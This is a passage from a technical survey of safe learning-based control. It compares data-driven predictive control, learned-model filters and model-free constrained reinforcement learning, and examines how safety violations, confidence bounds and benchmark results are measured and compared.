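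Berberich and colleagues prove that the system approaches the best steady state it can reach if it starts near a steady state and moves slowly while the first data are collected. Input limits hold throughout, but the method has no output limits, so it could not keep the cart away from the wall. The proof also assumes that the inputs remain persistently exciting. A successful controller has difficulty meeting this condition, because once the system settles, its inputs become nearly constant and the new data contain little information.

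Vahidi-Moghaddam, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Data-Driven Predictive Control*, do include state limits. They blend several local linear models, use them for MPC and then train a fast policy to imitate the MPC's decisions. With h ≤ 0 in the safe set, each planned step must satisfy

h(x̂⁺) ≤ (1 − γ) h(x̂) − γη (ε_w + ε_s + ε_c),

where x̂ is the predicted state and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it may approach the limit. The three ε terms bound the errors from disturbances, the model and the imitation, and η limits how quickly h can change. In a simulated cart-and-pendulum test, η was 1 and each error bound was 0.01, so the predicted state had to stay 0.03 inside the limit.

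This constraint protects the real system if all three bounds are correct and the MPC has a solution. The paper leaves recursive feasibility to future work. The error bounds are also hard to verify. The policy imitated the MPC with 98.66% accuracy on validation data, but overall accuracy does not bound the largest error. The model for this test needed 27,000 training samples collected under random inputs, which would be hard to obtain safely from a real pendulum.

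### When the system changes

Replacing old data with new data also helps when the system itself changes, for example as brakes wear. But until all the old data is gone, the controller plans with data from two different systems. If Bajelani and van Heusden's quadrotor dropped a payload, part of its 18-second record would be out of date for the next 18 seconds. A shorter record would be replaced sooner, but the record has to be long enough to remain informative.

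If the system changes, methods that retain all models consistent with every record can exclude the true model without detecting the change. Suppose x⁺ = ax + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and a recorded transition from x = 1 to 0.5 puts a between 0.4 and 0.6. Then a rises to 0.65, and a new transition from 1 to 0.65 puts it between 0.55 and 0.75. Combining the two ranges leaves 0.55 to 0.6, which excludes the true value. If a had risen to 0.85, the ranges would not have overlapped, and the controller could have detected the change. SageDynX has the same weakness because it never readmits a model that it has excluded.

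A bound on how fast the system can change avoids this error. If a can change by at most 0.01 per step, a record that determined it to within ±0.1 still determines it to within ±0.2 ten steps later. Old records then lose their influence gradually, but the controller must be more conservative.

The controller can also check whether each measured state lies in the reachable set it predicted. A state outside the set proves that the model set or the noise bound is wrong, but an error in either can go undetected while the states stay inside. Suppose a has risen to 0.65, the controller still uses the range 0.4 to 0.6, and the noise is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. From x = 1, a quarter of the next states fall outside the predicted set. From x = 0.2 only one in 20 does, and from x = 0 none do. The controller can therefore keep an outdated model indefinitely while the system is at rest,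 and can detect the error only after the system moves again.

Schoellig and colleagues describe *event-triggered learning*, which updates the model only when such a check shows that the model has become inaccurate. For systems that change, Vahidi-Moghaddam and colleagues instead propose updating the model when new data would make the stored records more informative. This criterion does not account for a record's age, so an outdated record could stay in memory because it is informative.

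### When the sensors miss part of the state

Most of the methods that use sets of models or Gaussian processes require measurements of the full state. If some state variables can't be measured, recent inputs and outputs can replace them, as in DeePC. Schoellig and colleagues warn that this substitute state can contain more numbers than necessary, and the data then fail a rank condition that some control designs require. Compressing the past outputs with a matrix computed from the data solves this problem.

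Measurement noise can also have a larger effect on the substitute state. Suppose the cart measures its distance from the wall every 0.1 seconds, with an error of up to 0.01 m. A speed calculated from two consecutive readings can be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s. If the calculated speed is 3 m/s, the controller has to allow for 3.2 m/s, which raises the stopping distance it must plan for from 4.5 to 5.12 m.

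An *observer* can reduce this error by combining the measurements with a model's predictions. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, connect an observer to a predictive safety filter. The observer also calculates a bound ē on a measure of its own error, which in its simplest form follows

ēₖ₊₁ = ρēₖ + σ,

where ρ < 1 determines how quickly old errors fade and σ is the most that new noise can add. With ρ = 0.67 and σ = 0.0225, the bound settles at 0.068 however large the initial error was. The filter then leaves room for this error as well as for future disturbances.

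In simulation, the filter kept a mass on a spring within its limits even though the sensor measured only its position. The unfiltered sine-wave input would have broken the limits immediately. But the observer and the filter both need a nominal model and a bound on the disturbances. For a system with unknown dynamics, someone would first have to learn such a model and bound its error.

### When the controller finds no safe plan

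Too little data can leave a controller without any plan. In the flat-ground simulation by Schoellig and colleagues, DeePC had no solution when the recorded data was much shorter than 51 steps. Noise, a change in the system or an overly large safety margin can also leave the controller without a plan later.

If the previous plan was safe, the controller can fall back on what remains of it, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter does. Brunke and colleagues prove that the constraints then hold at every step, even when an observer estimates the state, if the first search succeeded and the error bounds are correct.

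*An overview of systems-theoretic guarantees in data-driven model predictive control* describes another option for systems with random disturbances and limits that must hold with a chosen probability. If no feasible plan exists from the measured state, the controller starts its plan from the state it predicted one step earlier. This keeps the optimisation solvable, but the plan ignores the latest disturbance. For example, if the limit is 1, the predicted state was 0.9 and a gust has pushed the real state to 1.05, the new plan starts from 0.9 even though the system is already over the limit.

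*Soft constraints* allow the optimiser to exceed a limit at a price. The constraint g(x, u) ≤ 0 becomes g(x, u) ≤ ε, with ε ≥ 0, and the objective gains a penalty λ₁ε + λ₂ε². Suppose a filter minimises (u − 2)² because the agent has proposed u = 2, but the limit is u ≤ 1. The penalty determines what the filter does:

| Penalty | Executed action |
|---|---|
| ε | 1.5 |
| 2ε | 1 |
| 10ε² | 1.09 |
| 100ε² | 1.01 |

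In convex problems, a large enough linear penalty gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met. A quadratic penalty alone still allows a small violation here, however large its weight. How large the linear penalty must be depends on the proposed action. If the agent proposed 5 instead of 2, a penalty of 2ε would let the filter execute 4, and only a penalty of 8ε or more would keep the action at 1. An agent could violate the constraint by proposing an extreme action, unless the designer first restricts proposals to a known range.

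With soft constraints, the controller can find a plan even when no safe plan exists, so it has to monitor ε to check whether the plan is safe. Soft constraints are useful when a violation is unavoidable. For example, the cart 4 m from the wall at 3 m/s cannot stop in time, so a filter with hard constraints would find no plan. With a high enough penalty on the distance travelled past the wall's position, a filter with soft constraints would brake fully and hit the wall at 1 m/s.

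## How are violations and performance measured and compared?

A count of violations gives the same score to a cart that brakes fully but still hits a wall at 1 m/s and a cart that hits it at 3 m/s without braking. Researchers therefore use several measures, and which method looks best can depend on the measure.

### What the common measures leave out

Suppose three safety filters each protect a delivery robot for 100 episodes. An episode lasts 200 steps unless the robot crashes. Filter A replaces every action with a stop. Filter B lets the robot cut corners, and in 20 episodes the robot spends ten steps 1 cm beyond the limit. With filter C, the robot crashes in two episodes, each time at step 100 and 30 cm beyond the limit.

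| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a violation | 0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Episodes with a violation | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Largest violation | none | 1 cm | 30 cm |
| Goals reached | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| Actions changed | 100% | 8% | 3% |

Filter A has a perfect safety record but is useless, and trained agents can come close to this. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), the CPQ method had the fewest violations of the methods compared but never earned an acceptable reward.

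The share of steps with a violation makes crashes look rare, because a crash usually ends the episode and adds only one bad step. The share of failed episodes corrects this, but it rises with episode length and counts B's one-centimetre violation the same as C's crash.

*Severity* is how far the system goes beyond its limit. If the limit is h(x) ≤ 0, one measure is the largest h in each episode, and *FAITH* (2026) reports the average of this value beside the safety rate and the return. An average over failed episodes alone can mislead because preventing small failures can raise it. If a filter has nine failures of 1 cm and one of 50 cm, the average is 5.9 cm. An improved version that prevents the nine small failures has an average of 50 cm. Comparing methods only on episodes where all of them fail avoids this problem, and one table in *FAITH* reports severity for what it labels common failures.

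*Total failures in training* determine how often the owner has to repair the robot. They depend on both the failure rate and the length of training. A method that fails in 1% of 10,000 episodes breaks the robot 100 times, while one that fails in 5% of 500 episodes breaks it 25 times. Tests of the finished policy don't count these failures.

*Return* depends on the reward function, so its values are comparable only within one task. It can also rise because the agent violates its constraints. The *goal rate* is easier to interpret, but it does not distinguish a direct route from a long detour.

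The frequency and size of corrections show how much a filter interferes, but they don't measure safety. A filter may rarely intervene because the agent has learned to act safely or because the filter misses dangers. UPSi, for example, changed more actions than the older filter it was compared with but had fewer failures.

Computation time matters relative to the *control period*, the time between decisions. A controller that needs 36 ms for 98% of its decisions and 236 ms for the rest averages 40 ms. With a control period of 50 ms, it is still late once in 50 decisions, or every 2.5 seconds on average. Even the typical time can be too long. On a real seven-joint robot arm, *Data-Enabled Neighboring Extremal* (2025) found that DeePC took longer than the sampling time, while a fast approximation of it tracked the target about equally well. Planning fewer steps ahead also reduces computation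 time. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) replaced 12-step plans with one-step plans and a learned estimate of later costs, which cut solving time by almost two orders of magnitude.

Some benchmarks combine safety and performance in one ranking. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of operations research problems, first keeps the *Pareto-efficient* methods, those that no other method beats on reward or violations without doing worse on the other. It then ranks them using a weight α that sets the relative importance of reward and violations. Filter A would pass the first step, because no other filter in the example has as few violations. Scaling the scores can also hide differences in violations. If three methods have 0, 10 and 1,000 violations, the first two differ by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. *SafeOR-Gym* acknowledges that its normalisation can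 shrink large differences in violations and so occasionally favour high-reward methods.

### How much zero failures can prove

If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − α^(1/n).

| Episodes, none failed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
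|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n. Solving for n gives the number of episodes that a claim requires:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand, a researcher needs 2,995 episodes without a failure, or 4,603 for 99% confidence. If one episode fails, the 95% claim requires about 4,740 episodes in total.

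*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a learned safety filter on a small F1Tenth racing car in 30 runs of 25 seconds. Without the filter, the car crashed in every run, after 36 m on average. With the filter, it never crashed and covered 187 m on average. Thirty runs are enough to show that the filter helps, but they are consistent with a crash rate of up to 9.5%. Every run also started inside the method's verified safe set, so the result does not apply to other starting states.

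The formula assumes independent episodes, which is a problem when many of them test the same policy. Ten training runs with 128 test episodes each give 1,280 episodes but only ten policies. If all ten policies are safe, the chance that an eleventh training run produces an unsafe one could still be as high as 26%.

Tuning on the test episodes also invalidates the bound. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings, each with a true failure rate of 3%, for 100 episodes per setting. The chance that at least one setting has no failures is about 62%. Reporting only that setting would make a filter with a 3% failure rate appear never to fail, so the final test needs fresh episodes.

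Differences in failure counts between methods can also arise by chance. Suppose one method fails in none of 100 episodes and another fails in five of 100. If both were equally safe, the chance that all five failures would come from the same method is about 6%. The result suggests that the first method is safer, but 6% is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

### Test suites and what they count as safe

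OpenAI researchers published Safety Gym in 2019, and many later papers use its tasks or versions of them. *AutoCost* (2023) describes three of its robots: a point with one motor for turning and one for driving, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged "doggo". The robots have to reach a goal area or push a box into it. The obstacles include pillars, which a robot can hit, and *hazards*, which are areas on the floor that a robot can cross but incurs a cost for entering. *Safe CoR* (2024) describes a goal task with eight hazards and a button task in which the robot must press the correct one of four buttons while avoiding five hazards and four moving obstacles.

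In the goal task, the reward at each step is the reduction in distance to the target (*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, 2025), and hitting a hazard or pillar incurs a cost of 1. A robot that stands still in a safe place therefore receives no reward and incurs no cost, like the robot behind filter A.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a newer suite for navigation and locomotion. Oh and colleagues point out that it gives the agent more than 40 continuous observations and no information about the dynamics. This suits model-free methods, but a predictive controller must either learn a model from those observations first or use recorded trajectories of a highly nonlinear system.

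In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved tasks of this kind onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. Their suite has eight tasks with three difficulty levels each. In one, a spider-like robot must keep some of its legs off the ground, one more at each level. They trained seven model-free safe learning methods and an unconstrained one for 500 million steps, usually with ten repetitions, and tested each final policy over 128 episodes. No method was best on all tasks, and learning safe policies from camera images remained largely unsolved. At 50 decisions per second, a real robot would need about 116 continuous days to complete 500 million steps.

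Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. Where the cost is 1 per violation, a policy that spends 24 steps per episode outside its limits counts as safe. Such budgets are also easy to misread. *Safe CoR* sets its limit for the goal task at 0.025, which equals 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps if it is an average per step.

Tasks with similar names can have different costs. In the velocity tasks that *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* describes, the cost is the robot's speed. In *CRAX*, the cost is 1 above a speed limit and 0 below it. A robot moving at 2 m/s where the limit is 3 m/s has a cost of 2 per step by the first definition and 0 by the second.

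*safe-control-gym* (2021) was designed to compare control methods with learning methods. It contains a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors, one moving only vertically and the other in a vertical plane. The tasks are to stabilise each system or make it follow a path. Control methods can use the equations of motion and the constraints in symbolic form, while learning methods can use the same simulation without them. Researchers can apply the same disturbances to the inputs, measurements and inertial properties for every method, and compare performance, data use and safety. The main limitation is that the systems are small, and methods that work on a cart-pole may be too slow or too cautious for a walking robot.

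The largest learned policies, *vision-language-action models*, have their own tests. These neural networks control robots from camera images and written instructions. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a method that trains such models further with constrained reinforcement learning. SafeVLA's cost applies only to the environment built for it, so the scores do not carry over to other tests. LIBERO-Safety counts a task as successful only if the robot also did it safely, so its success rates differ from those of the original tasks.

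### Recent comparisons between families

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares model-free learning with and without an MPC-based filter in a two-dimensional navigation task. The comparison also includes a filter that uses an *oracle* to determine whether an action is safe, and two earlier methods designed to avoid states from which the agent cannot return.

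| Method | Final reward | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a filter | 959 ± 49 | 4.6% |
| Reversibility-aware control | 968 ± 40 | 4.0% |
| Leave No Trace | 376 ± 110 | 6.1% |
| PPO with the oracle filter | 782 ± 88 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the MPC-based filter | 843 ± 101 | 0.0% |

The MPC-based filter prevented violations but earned about 12% less reward than PPO. Its lead over the oracle filter is smaller than either standard deviation, so the order of those two is uncertain. Leave No Trace had the lowest reward and the most violations, so a low reward does not show that a method is cautious. Early in training, the MPC-based filter aborted many episodes because it was still learning the limits. On a real robot, each abort might require a reset, which the violation rate does not include.

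*MPCritic* (2025) trained two agents with the TD3 algorithm. One chose its actions by solving a ten-step MPC problem with learned parts, and the other used an ordinary neural network policy. All states had to stay between −1 and 1. In the last ten episodes of training, over ten repetitions, the MPC agent had a cumulative reward of about −65, compared with −136 for the network. In the worst case, the MPC agent violated the state limits 3 times, compared with 49 for the network. The MPC agent's planning problem included those limits, which probably explains much of the difference, but this did not prevent every violation.

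*CAPSULE* (2026) compared a filter based on a learned ensemble model with several baselines, including a Lagrangian agent, on three simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the filter had the fewest violations and the Lagrangian agent the most. The Lagrangian agent also earned more reward, which the paper attributes to its failure to respect the constraints. The ensemble was trained on offline data beforehand, so the violation counts do not show how many violations would occur if it learned from scratch.

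Two other comparisons between model-free and learned-model methods, described in earlier sections, gave opposite results. The vehicle tests of He and colleagues favoured the filter without a dynamics model, while the walking-robot tests of Eisele and colleagues favoured the learned model. The tasks, data and model quality all differed, so the results do not contradict each other.

None of these comparisons includes data-driven predictive control. Recent papers often test one version of it against others. *Atlas-DeePC* (2026), for example, compares its controller with two other data-driven predictive controllers in 500 simulations of the Reacher robot arm. Earlier Turtlebot and quadrotor tests by Selim and colleagues (2022) included model-free baselines, but no baseline that learned a neural network model for planning.

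### Why these comparisons are often unfair

Methods from different families rarely start with the same data. Suppose a predictive filter needs 1,000 episodes of random actions, 300 of which end in a crash, and then never crashes again. A Lagrangian agent starts with no data and crashes 150 times while it learns. A graph that begins after the data collection shows 0 crashes for the filter and 150 for the agent, although the filter's total is 300. Leaving out the earlier crashes is fair if the data already exist, for instance from years of normal operation, but otherwise they should be counted.

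Testing controllers on the same data can also favour one of them. When *Atlas-DeePC* ran a competing controller, Select-DPC, on the paper's own data set, the arm did not track its target successfully. The researchers therefore used the data set that Select-DPC's developers had published. This was more generous to Select-DPC, but it made the outcome depend on the choice of data as well as on the controllers.

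Backup controllers and other prior knowledge have a similar effect. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) compared methods that start from a known safe controller with constrained learning methods on four control tasks. With limited training, the methods that started from a safe controller tended to be safer and perform better, while the constrained learning methods had to violate constraints to learn what was unsafe. One way to separate the effect of the backup from that of the method is to give every method the same backup. If a Lagrangian agent with a simple braking rule does as well as a predictive filter with that rule, the prediction has added little.

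Knowledge of the dynamics matters even more. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports 100% safety and better performance than all its baselines on a quadrotor with ten state variables. The method uses exact equations of motion, so these results do not show what a filter could achieve if it had to learn the dynamics.

The methods also receive different information about the constraints. A predictive controller receives a formula for the position of a wall, whereas a Lagrangian agent may receive only a cost of 1 after each collision. Giving the agent a cost that rises near the wall would make the comparison more equal but would also change the learning problem.

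The next table shows these differences by family. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the guarantees of the learned-model and data-driven families depend on the error bounds and the controller's design.

| Family | Prior knowledge | Type of guarantee | Safety during training | Online computation | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free methods | Reward and a cost or failure signal; sometimes a safe controller | None built in; budgets limit mean cost, and some learned filters have conditional guarantees | Usually learns from violations, unless a filter exists beforehand | Usually one pass through a network; some filters add a small optimisation | Vision-language-action models for robots |
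| Learned-model methods | Limits and initial data; often a safe controller and bounds on model error | Probabilistic or worst-case if the error bounds hold; often none for neural networks in practice | Can have few failures once initial data exist | From one network pass to more than 10 s per decision | Simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables |
| Data-driven predictive control | Limits, varied recordings, and usually near-linear dynamics and a noise bound | Exact for linear systems without noise; worst-case for bounded noise if a safe plan or backup exists | Can protect from the first training step once recordings exist | An optimisation at every step, sometimes longer than the control period | Real seven-joint arm; simulated 12-state quadrotor for a safety filter |

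The entries in the last column come from different kinds of tests. The seven-joint arm was tested on tracking and computing time, and the 12-state quadrotor received random commands instead of a learning agent's proposals. For the vision-language-action models, safety was measured as a cumulative cost.
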